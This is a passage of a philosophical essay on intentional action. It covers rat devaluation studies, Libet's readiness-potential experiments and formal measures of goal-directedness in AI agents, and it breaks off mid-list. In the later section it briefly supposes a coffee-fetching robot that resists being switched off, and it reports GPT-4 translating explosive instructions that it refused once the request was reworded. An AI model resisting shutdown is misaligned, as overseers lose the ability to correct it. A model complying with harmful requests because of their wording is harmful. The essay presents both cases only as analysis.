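Heyes and Dickinson give the example that they would have been misled by testing whether thirst makes rats work harder for sugar water. A researcher might expect it to if the rats' pressing is intentional. But experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, published in 1988 and 1989, showed that it would be wrong to conclude from a negative result that the pressing isn't intentional.

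Steven Byrnes describes the procedure in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both the lever and the chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. But other rats that had already tried sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain present, pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

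The first rats had apparently learned what the lever did, but hadn't yet discovered that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same thing with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats that were no longer very hungry kept pressing for pellets at the same rate unless they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry.

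Other actions by the same animals may need no such experience. In a 1992 study that Byrnes describes, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing after they had eaten their fill, but seldom opened the flap to the food. Something similar happened to Dickinson in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he went looking for watermelon because he was thirsty, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. He was surely walking to the stalls on purpose, although his desire for watermelon did not yet reflect his new aversion to it.

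The opposite error is also possible. Robinson and Berridge repeatedly showed rats a small stick just before spraying very salty water into their mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the stick. The researchers then gave them drugs that produce a severe need for salt. The rats rushed to the stick and gnawed it, though they had never tasted salt while needing it. This seems cleverer than what the thirsty rats did, but gnawing the stick had never produced salt, and Byrnes attributes the change to an innate circuit. Behaviour can therefore suit a new need at once without resting on a belief about what the action will achieve.

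### When an action becomes a habit

A rat can pass the devaluation test early in training and fail it later. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less when the food was devalued, while rats that had earned 500 did not. Psychologists call pressing that persists after devaluation a *habit*, because the situation triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another.

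Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because a rat loses track of the link between its effort and its rewards, not because of the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat presses at a steady high rate, so it no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its effort. This explains why the schedule of rewards also seems to matter. When every press has the same chance of producing food, a rat that presses faster gets more. Rats tend to form habits more readily when food becomes available only after unpredictable delays, so that pressing faster makes little difference.

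It also explains an experiment with children aged three and four by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), which the lecture slides *Training Effects* summarise. One group could choose between two actions, each of which played a different video clip. The other group could perform only one action at a time, though the researchers matched how often the children performed each one. All the children then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those trained with a choice favoured the action that played the other clip, while those trained on one action at a time performed both equally. The children who had a choice presumably kept noticing which action led to which clip.

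But having a choice does not always prevent habits. Rats in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020) had long been choosing between a saccharin lever and a cocaine lever, and mostly chose saccharin. After the researchers paired saccharin with illness, the rats' saccharin intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. Yet when neither lever delivered anything, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, just as rats without the aversion did.

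The drop in drinking is important because a rat that keeps pressing for devalued food may have formed a habit, or the attempt to devalue the food may have failed. Here the attempt had clearly worked, at least when the saccharin was in front of the rats. As the thirsty rats show, it may not have worked when the rats were only thinking of saccharin at a distance.

The evidence that long training produces habits is much weaker in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, while people with less practice did not. De Wit and colleagues (2018) published five experiments in which extra training did not produce habits. Pool and colleagues (2022), working across several laboratories, found no clear overall effect of the amount of training either. People do form habits,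 so the laboratory training may have been too short, or the participants may have been paying too much attention to their choices. Some researchers also doubt that devaluation should be the main test of habit.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a *person* is acting unintentionally. A practised typist hits the keys out of habit, and might keep hitting a letter's old position for a while after someone rearranged the keyboard, but she is still writing her letter on purpose. Habits can be parts of an intentional action, so a test of one small movement can miss the larger purpose it serves.

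### A program that plans

The hardest objection to these tests is that a very simple computer program can pass them. The program keeps one table of how likely each outcome is after each action, which it updates by counting what happens, and another of how much each outcome is worth. It calculates the gain from pressing and presses if the gain is greater than a small cost for effort. With made-up numbers, the results are as follows:

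| Situation | Chance of food if it presses | Chance if it waits | Value of food | Gain from pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Food devalued | 0.05 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Contingency degraded | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Omission schedule | 0 | 1 | 10 | −10 |

When the food loses its value, the program stops pressing at once, without having to receive the spoiled food first. Once it has learned an omission schedule, it stops pressing and doesn't start again, so it does better than the pigeon. A simpler program might store a single score for pressing and raise it whenever pressing has a good result. That program would have a habit, and would keep pressing for devalued food until bad results lowered the score. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the first design *model-based* and the second *model-free*, though Byrnes doubts that this division helps us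 understand brains.

The planning program doesn't refute Heyes and Dickinson. They proposed that an action warrants an intentional explanation only if it meets their requirement, which leaves open whether meeting it is enough. If passing the tests were enough, the program would have intentions too. Still, it is easy to treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, for example, sets out two similar requirements, knowledge of what one's actions cause and a representation of the goal, and then describes goal-directed action as intentional.

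There are good reasons to resist that conclusion. The program's table could just as well be about something else, such as rain, and the same is true of the internal state of Dennett's simple thermostat. A change to the number in the value column is neither good nor bad for the program, whereas a rat's liking for sugar depends on its hunger and its past illnesses. The program would probably also fail Bennett's unity condition, because it has so few inputs and outputs.

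Donald Davidson would have required far more. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, he held that a dog can't have a belief about a cat without many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and can move about. The usual reply is that such a strict view would make it doubtful whether any two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. A weaker version of the requirement still seems reasonable, and a table with two entries contains very few beliefs.

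Allen suggests another possible requirement, that a system be able to tell when its own representations are misleading. A thermostat can't distinguish a cold room from a hand pulling on its coil. He reports an anecdote about male vervet monkeys that behaved better towards an infant when they could see its mother watching. After encountering a one-way mirror that hid her a few times, they spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. The program can't tell when its table is misleading. If someone altered the table overnight, the program would act on the new numbers. But an engineer could add a check for tampering, as well as sensors and a battery that made charging more valuable as it ran down. Each addition would weaken the case against the program, but, as with Dennett's thermostat, no single one would clearly settle the matter.

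The program can also be seen as a rough account of how intention works in a rat. A rat's brain must somehow combine what the rat has learned about the lever with how it now feels about sugar. Finding a calculation like the program's in the brain wouldn't show that the rat lacked a belief and a desire, just as finding motor neurons wouldn't show that a woman didn't mean to raise her hand. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes theories on which the brain has belief-like representations of what is probable and desire-like representations of what is valuable.

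So the program shows that passing the tests doesn't prove intention, but it may also be part of the mechanism of intention. Both can be true because something can help explain intention without having it, just as a bicycle pump helps explain how a heart works without being one.

How much the tests establish depends partly on what intentional action requires. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes acting in a way that is in fact reasonable from acting because one is aware of one's reasons. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running has a purpose, but may not have considered whether he is trying to reach the door or to be seen by the driver. Butterfill thinks rats act purposively without awareness of reasons. If he is right, devaluation can be good evidence of purpose in a rat, but it can't show that the rat acts for reasons in the way a person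 can.

Good performance on a planning task doesn't guarantee that an animal plans. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) reports that a computer model that learns by association, with no explicit plan, reproduced the main patterns in two well-known studies of planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. Heyes, in *Simple minds*, warns against ignoring such explanations, but also against assuming that they are correct just because they are simpler. The devaluation experiments have an advantage here because in them a stored response and knowledge of the outcome lead to different behaviour.

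Even a rat that passes may not have begun the action itself. *Hierarchical Action Control* discusses a model in which the sight of the lever creates an urge to press. The urge brings the sugar to mind, and the rat then presses or holds back depending on how much it values the sugar. Its belief and desire therefore determine whether it presses, but the sight of the lever starts the process. The model was partly a response to the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's complaint that cognitive theories left the animal "buried in thought", with nothing to make it act.

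## Moving the wrist at will: testing whether an action is self-initiated

If the sight of a lever can trigger a rat's action, an experiment on self-initiated action should leave out any similar cue. The physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to do this by asking people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it. He wanted to find out whether their brains began to prepare the movement before or after they became aware of wanting to move.

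### Timing an urge

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow change in voltage builds up on the scalp before people make a movement at a time they choose, sometimes starting more than a second ahead. They called it the *readiness potential*. Other brain activity obscures it in a single recording, so researchers record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment of movement, and average the signal that precedes it.

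Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, added a clock. A trial went like this:

1. A spot of light circled a screen like the second hand of a clock, but took only 2.56 seconds to go round.
2. After one full circle, the participant flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. The researchers had asked her to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move.
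3. Electrodes recorded the voltage at her scalp and the moment when the muscle in her forearm became active.
4. A few seconds later, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

Five students did this in series of 40 movements. In other series they reported when they felt themselves actually move, or when they felt a faint pulse on the back of the hand. The researchers knew when each pulse had occurred, so they could measure how accurate the pulse reports were.

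| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Start of the readiness potential, in series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Start of the readiness potential, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
| Reported moment of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Reported moment of moving | 86 ms |

In the 20 series behind the 535 ms figure, the readiness potential began about 350 ms before the reported urge. On average, the students judged that the pulse to the hand came 47 ms earlier than it did. If they also judged the urge to be 47 ms too early, it came about 150 ms before the movement, and the gap was wider than 350 ms.

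Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act unconsciously, but they did not rule out a role for consciousness. Students sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. Libet thought the last 150 to 200 ms before the movement left time for a conscious "veto" of this kind. He also left open the possibility that people consciously initiate actions they have deliberated about.

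### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion holds only if the students' reports are roughly right. Two ways of reporting the spot's position gave similar results, which is some evidence that they are. But the students also reported moving before their muscles had done anything, perhaps because they were noticing the brain's command to move. The average time they gave for the urge also ranged from 54 ms before the movement in one series to 422 ms in another. Their errors about the urge would still have to be much larger than their errors about the pulse to close a gap of 350 ms. But nobody can check the time of an urge as they can the time of a pulse, and the reported times seem to depend on the method.

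*The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition* (Haggard, 2019) describes an alternative method that Matsuhashi and Hallett tried in 2008. They played tones at random times and asked people to hold still if they already intended to move when they heard one. From the movements that the tones prevented, they estimated that people could detect an intention 1.42 seconds before moving. Haggard interprets this as "latent" awareness: people can acknowledge an intention when prompted well before they notice it unprompted. If that counts as awareness, it began earlier relative to movement than the readiness potential did in Libet's unplanned series.

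Libet also has to assume that the urge is the conscious intention that matters. *The performance of mind* (2026) objects that the participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This seems right, because a student who agrees to flex her wrist at some point in the next few seconds flexes it intentionally under the description "doing what the experiment asks", though she may never have intended to flex it at that exact moment.

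Even without these problems, Libet would have shown only that the urge has an unconscious cause. The urge could still cause the wrist to move, unless something like the exclusion argument rules that out. The remaining assumption has turned out to be the most open to challenge: that the brain starts to initiate this particular movement when the readiness potential begins.

### Random drift to a threshold

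Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that nothing in particular happens when the readiness potential appears to start. An *accumulator* adds up its input over time and triggers a response when the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists already used accumulators to model decisions about what people see, such as whether a dark patch in fog is a car. Schurger and colleagues applied one to the decision when to move. In each small step of time:

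change in activity = constant push − (leak × activity) + random noise

The push represents the general demand to move at some point in the trial. The leak drains a fixed proportion of the activity, so the push alone would raise activity to a certain level (the push divided by the leak) and hold it there. That level is below the threshold with the settings that best fitted people's behaviour. The noise moves activity up and down until it happens to cross the threshold, and then the person moves.

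Averaging backwards from each movement makes random drift look like a process with an early start. Suppose a share price wanders at random for years, and someone averages the weeks before every occasion on which it climbed to $100 for the first time in months. The average will rise smoothly towards $100 and seem to begin rising on a particular day, although nothing happened that day. In the same way, researchers who study only the seconds before a movement select the stretches in which the noise drifted upwards.

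Schurger and colleagues suggest using "decision" only for the moment when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 ms before the movement on average. On this account, the decision and the awareness of it come at about the same time, so there is no longer a puzzling gap between them, as there was in Libet's interpretation.

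Libet had considered a similar objection in 1983. He replied that something would still have to bias the random process when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still have initiated the act by then. But the accumulator needs no new bias at that point, because its bias is present from the beginning of the trial. The potential's apparent start comes from the selection.

The model did well in two tests. Schurger and colleagues chose its settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential up to 150 ms before the movement. In the other test, participants did Libet's task, but a click sometimes told them to press a button at once. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The researchers compared each person's fastest third of responses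 with the slowest third, and found that the voltage in the half-second before the click had been more negative when the response was fast. The click was unpredictable, so participants couldn't have been preparing for it. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, so a general build-up of readiness doesn't explain the result. The researchers left out trials in which participants said "coincidence" to report that the click came just as they were about to move.

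Schurger and colleagues were careful to say that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous fluctuations, and that they had not proved that it does.

### What the build-up reflects

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that readers have overstated the role of the noise. The evidence for it is indirect, and a model in which activity accumulates without randomness can explain the data similarly. Even in Schurger's model, the constant push contributes more than the noise. When Bogler and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, 52.7% of the movements came within five seconds, while the push was still raising activity. Without the push, the model took implausibly long to produce a movement.

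This correction is useful, and it also affects where an intention might fit into the model. The push represents the participant's compliance with the task. If her conscious decision to take part sets the push, her intention produces the movement and the noise helps determine when it happens. In an example from Schurger and colleagues, someone who leaves a cup of coffee within reach while reading a newspaper will drink it on purpose, even if chance fluctuations determine the exact second of each sip.

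More recent experiments make it harder to treat the early readiness potential as a hidden decision. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked, but to stop if they heard a tone and say whether they had been preparing to press. Earlier studies of this kind had found a readiness potential before the tone when people said yes. Gavenas and colleagues found one only in trials where the tone came too late for the person to stop. In the other trials, the early build-up was much the same whether or not people said they had been preparing. A noisy accumulator model fitted this result if people's answers depended on which way activity moved just after the tone. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may instead have depended on a different brain signal. One candidate was a rhythm over the motor cortex, which was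 weaker when people said yes, but one of their two statistical analyses did not favour a real difference.

*Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (2026) likewise reports a negative voltage before moves in a sliding-block game, of about the same size whether or not players were aware of making them. This voltage appeared further back on the head than the usual readiness potential. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the voltage in single trials is negative before only about two-thirds of movements and positive before the rest, so a negative build-up can hardly be a step that every movement requires.

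Brain activity closer to the movement matches awareness better. In EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will*, single neurons in a person's motor cortex fired at about the reported moment of intention, and the timing of the two varied together from trial to trial. In the Weizmann Institute's *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, researchers could decode the commitment to act about 250 ms before the movement, when participants reported already being aware of it. Jeay-Bizot concludes in *From intention to action* that neuroscientists have yet to show that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them. That seems a fair summary of the research on *when* people move, although this research doesn't show that awareness causes the movement.

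### Predicting the choice

In a study published in 2008, Soon, Brass, Heinze and Haynes tried to predict which of two buttons people would choose. People in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, while a stream of letters served as a clock. A computer program used patterns of activity near the front of the brain to predict the button up to about seven seconds before people said they had decided. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

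This is better than chance, but far less accurate than we would expect if the scanner were detecting a decision. People are bad at choosing randomly, and often switch buttons after pressing the same one a few times. Lages and Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program given only a person's previous choices could predict the next one about as well. The scanner may therefore have picked up a leaning left over from earlier trials. A leaning can influence a decision without being one, just as someone who usually orders coffee can walk into a café leaning towards it before she has decided what to order.

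Predictions of when someone will move have been more accurate, but over shorter periods. In 2011, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman recorded from neurons in the brains of epilepsy patients. Using 256 neurons, they could predict the decision to move with over 80% accuracy 700 ms before the reported urge. Gavenas and colleagues cite a study that used scalp recordings to predict movements about 620 ms ahead, with 78% accuracy. Schurger and colleagues argue that the selection problem also affects results like Fried's. The prediction program learns to tell early from late activity in stretches that all ended in a movement, where random drift will also have moved towards the threshold. A harder test is to run the program continuously and count how often it predicts a movement that never comes. If activity often approaches the threshold and falls back, there should be many false alarms.

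Still, noise may not be the whole explanation. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) found activity across the cortex that predicted, several seconds ahead, when thirsty mice would pull a lever for water. As some mice practised, researchers could predict their pulls less far ahead. It isn't obvious why pure noise would change in this way, so learning probably alters the preparation too.

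### Choices that matter

Flicking a wrist is a strange example of free action, because its timing has no consequences. Maoz, Yaffe, Koch and Mudrik (2019) compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones by having participants press a button to choose between two charities. In some trials their choice could determine which charity received $1,000, while in others both would receive $500 whatever they chose. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or much smaller before the consequential ones.

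So the readiness potential can't be a general sign that the brain has decided something, and experiments on wrist movements don't justify conclusions about decisions such as whether to marry or commit murder. But the result doesn't show that consequential decisions begin consciously, because other unconscious processes might precede them without showing up in this signal.

Having a reason to act doesn't always remove the readiness potential. Haggard describes an experiment by Khalighinejad and colleagues in which participants waited for a visual task that might take a long time to begin, and could press a key to skip the wait. A clear readiness potential came before these skips, but not before key presses that the researchers had told them to make. Saving time was a reason to skip but didn't favour any exact moment, which may be why the signal looked like Libet's. The recordings also became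 more alike from trial to trial in the last second and a half before a skip. An accumulator could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before voluntary actions, so the brain may actively reduce the noise when someone acts for a reason.

### Five criteria that come apart

Haggard lists five features that people associate with voluntary action: it has no immediate outside trigger, isn't habitual, aims at a goal, is spontaneous, and feels to the agent like her own. He doesn't think any one is necessary, but suggests that several together may be enough. The cases below, some of them his, show how each feature can fail as a test by itself.

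| Criterion | Meets it without seeming voluntary | Seems voluntary without meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside trigger | Doubling up at a sudden stomach pain | Braking for a child in the road |
| Not habitual | A twitch when a surgeon stimulates the motor cortex | A practised typist's keystrokes |
| Goal-directed | A robber fly's turn towards its prey | Picking up a pebble for no reason |
| Spontaneous | A random muscle twitch | Leaving for a long-planned appointment |
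| Experienced as one's own | Feeling that one did what someone else did | Raising an arm under hypnosis, which feels passive |

The criteria can also conflict. Libet made movements spontaneous by removing every reason to move at one moment rather than another. If an experimenter gives people a reason to choose by making one option clearly better, that option works almost like an instruction. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) observes that most neuroscientific studies have tested just one of the criteria, and this conflict may be why.

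Haggard proposes that an internally generated action is one that draws on so much information, over such a long time, that no single trigger stands out. Voting in an election, for instance, is a clear case of voluntary action, yet it depends on many outside events, such as what the candidates have said and done. On this view, a self-initiated action can have as many outside causes as any other, and an action can be more or less self-initiated. The proposal fits voting well but not the wrist movement, which apparently draws on very little information.

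### Flies and pigeons

Animals provide a way to test whether spontaneity or an inner origin is enough to make a movement intentional. The eyes of larval zebrafish jump from side to side every few seconds without any obvious trigger. *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades* (2021) found that neurons at the back of the brain become steadily more active, and the eyes move when this activity reaches a fairly constant level. The researchers could predict when many of the jumps would happen by extending the rise in activity forward in time. These movements begin inside the fish, through a process much like Schurger's accumulator, but nothing about them suggests that the fish means to move its eyes.

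One might object that the fish is too predictable, and that a real agent could always do something else. In 2007, Alexander Maye and colleagues studied less predictable behaviour in fruit flies. They attached the flies to a device that measured their attempts to turn, and surrounded them with a plain white drum so that turning didn't change what they saw. The flies still kept trying to turn left and right. If this were just noise in the nervous system, the turns should have come at random intervals, like clicks from a Geiger counter. Instead they came in clusters with long gaps between them, in a pattern that simple random models didn't reproduce. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain has a mechanism that generates variable behaviour.

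This is good evidence that animals do more than respond to stimuli. It doesn't show that a fly intends its turns, since natural selection could favour varied movement because it helps flies find food or avoid being caught. The mechanism could also be entirely deterministic, since a system like the weather can follow fixed laws and still be very hard to predict.

The psychologists Allen Neuringer and Greg Jensen argued in 2010 for a closer connection between unpredictability and voluntary action, based on experiments in which animals are rewarded for varying their behaviour. In a 1985 experiment, Suzanne Page and Neuringer gave pigeons food for a sequence of eight pecks on left and right keys, but only if it differed from each of their last 50 sequences. The pigeons learned to produce highly varied sequences. When they received food just as often whatever they pecked, their sequences became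 much more repetitive, so rewarding variation had kept them varied. Pigeons could also learn to vary their pecks when the keys were one colour and repeat a fixed sequence when they were another.

The experimenter had made these pigeons unpredictable, so unpredictable behaviour can still be under outside control. Neuringer and Jensen take this as a strength of their account, in which an action is voluntary if its predictability depends on its consequences. A tennis player, for example, varies her serve against a good opponent but always drives home on the correct side of the road. This test is more demanding than unpredictability alone, but a simple program could pass it, as one could pass the tests that Heyes and Dickinson proposed for rats. The program would need to make its choices more random when variety earned points and less random when it didn't. Likewise, an AI agent can act without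 a prompt for each step, but that doesn't show whether it has goals of its own.

People seem to use this kind of pattern when they judge others. In 2007, Neuringer, Jensen and Piff showed participants series of choices and asked how well each represented the voluntary choices of a real person. Computer programs had generated all of the choices. The programs with the highest ratings followed a short formula, choosing each option roughly in proportion to how often it had been rewarded, with some randomness in the order. Participants gave lower ratings to programs that nearly always picked the best option or chose among the options about equally.

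### The feeling of having done it

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that the feeling of doing something is an inference, although it seems to give the person who acts better evidence than any observer has. In summarising his work with Thalia Wheatley, *The biological function of consciousness* states that people may perceive an action as consciously caused if a consistent thought comes before it and no other cause seems likely.

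Wegner and Wheatley tested this in 1999. A participant and another person, who was secretly working for the researchers, used the same mouse to move a cursor over a picture of small objects. Every so often they stopped, and the participant rated how far she had intended the stop. She also heard words through headphones. On some trials the other person forced the cursor to stop on an object, such as a swan, and the participant heard "swan" shortly before or after the stop. Participants rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

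The effect was limited, since average ratings stayed well short of the top of the scale. The participants also did have a hand on the mouse, so it wasn't absurd for them to claim some of the credit. But people can also make the opposite mistake and be completely unaware that they are producing an action. In *facilitated communication*, a helper steadies the hand of someone who can't speak while that person appears to type. When researchers showed the pair different pictures, the typed answers named what the *helper* had seen. Many helpers sincerely believed that they were contributing nothing, even though they were composing meaningful sentences, which looks clearly goal-directed.

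Wegner concluded from evidence like this that the experience of conscious will is an illusion, in that it doesn't reveal what causes our actions. Haggard accepts that people reconstruct some of the experience afterwards, but thinks this can't be the whole explanation. If people inferred their intentions just by watching their own bodies move, someone with Tourette's syndrome should experience tics as voluntary, and no one should feel an intention when no movement follows. But when surgeons weakly stimulate the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, patients sometimes report an urge to move a particular part of the body, even though it stays still. A stronger current at the same place often moves that part. This suggests that some of the feeling comes from the brain's preparation for movement, before there is any action to interpret.

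Haggard's argument seems to work against the extreme view that the feeling is always invented afterwards. Wegner can reply that the feeling might come from the preparation without causing the movement. But the mouse experiment can't establish that the feeling doesn't cause the movement, because it shows only that people can be wrong about what they caused. People also see water on dry roads, and nobody concludes that they never see real water. A person's sense that she meant to do something is fallible evidence that she did mean to, and it is weakest when someone else contributed to the action or a suggestive thought came just before it.

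## A mouse looking for cheese: measuring goal-directedness in artificial agents

Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have used simulated mice and similar artificial agents to develop ways of calculating whether something is pursuing a goal. A simulated mouse can't report whether it felt that it was acting on purpose, but a researcher can run it thousands of times, move the cheese, and change the effect of each step, which is much harder with a person or a pigeon. Most of the groups start from Dennett's intentional stance, but they disagree about what to calculate.

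### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of an object's path through a maze. The object is a yellow triangle among four coloured balloons, but it could equally have been a mouse among four pieces of cheese.

If the object is a *device*, its next move depends only on what is directly in front of it and on its last move. "Turn when you meet a wall" is a rule of this kind. If it is an *agent*, it has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route there, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the possible devices, or over all the goals and error rates. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then:

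probability that it is an agent = P(path if agent) / [P(path if agent) + P(path if device)]

| Path | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Whether a path is attributed to an agent or a device depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. One path headed for the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. It looked more like a device's path until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. The random path counts as a device's only because the calculation has no third option.

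A purely reactive system can still count as an agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A mechanistic description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas the intentional description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. For a thermostat, the mechanistic description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as short as the intentional one, "keep the room near the set temperature", so neither has a clear advantage.

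### Changing what the mouse's moves do

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly without trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau's method could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent because it uses only a system's actual behaviour. The paper defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

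Their mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. A *causal influence diagram* represents this with variables joined by arrows, each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

mouse's decision → mouse's position → utility (1 for getting the cheese, 0 for missing it)

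If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%. Suppose the researcher then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It should also change direction if, instead, the ice starts sending it the wrong way 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues add a variable to the diagram for the rule that governs each part of the situation, including the mouse's decisions. Experiments then show whether changing the rule for the ice or the cheese changes the mouse's rule.

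A thermostat fails this test, much as the pigeon did on the omission schedule. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They also count the training process in *reinforcement learning*, where rewards strengthen successful behaviour, as an agent, but usually not the finished program, because it no longer adapts. It seems right that simple systems get much of their purpose from whatever made them, and Bennett gave natural selection a similar role. But whether an object is an agent then depends on how much of its history we include. Language models complicate this further, since a trained model can still change its behaviour when a prompt describes different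 consequences.

### What the mouse intends

An action has many effects, and an agent usually cares about only some of them. Suppose the mouse runs right, which gets it the cheese and also leaves footprints in some sawdust. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to tell which effect the mouse intended. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the mouse would get the cheese even by sitting still, sitting still would be just as good as running, so it intends to get the cheese. If sitting still would produce only the footprints, the mouse would still have reason to run, so it doesn't intend to leave them.

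In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By the paper's definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. The definition covers the intention *with which* someone acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from whether the act itself is intentional. Many people would say that Bob destroyed the car knowingly, and some would blame him as much as if he had intended to.

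People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Under the full definition, she intends every outcome in a smallest set that, if guaranteed anyway, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but that is not in the set, so she doesn't intend it. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that can fetch coffee only if it resists being switched off intends to resist, because it would skip that step if it were sure to stay on anyway.

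The definition doesn't solve the problem of the nervous climber, whose grip loosened because the thought of letting go unnerved him. It takes a decision as given and is used to identify what the decision was for, but the climber never decided to let go.

Applying the definition literally requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No real system meets these conditions exactly.

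The behavioural test works well on CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route, which suggests its goal was to get the coin.

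The results for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, are harder to interpret. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word but continued if the user said "apple", which shows that not just any word would make it stop.

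But a user can guarantee an outcome to a language model only by adding words to the prompt, and those words may have other effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". It more likely refused because the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for, though a naive use of the test would imply that it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. The aspirin result may have a similar explanation, since "an ambulance is on the way" also makes it safer to discuss aspirin.

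### Scoring the mouse in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They object that Kenton's method can find an agent in one diagram of a mouse but not in another diagram of the same mouse, because the result depends on which variables someone has labelled as rules. Their score measures how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a goal than by assuming random choice.

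Suppose the mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Propose a goal by giving each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Describe how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume that its choices are as random as they can be while still achieving that much success. This is the *maximum entropy* principle, and it avoids building in any assumption except the goal.
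3. Find the level of competence that best predicts the real mouse.
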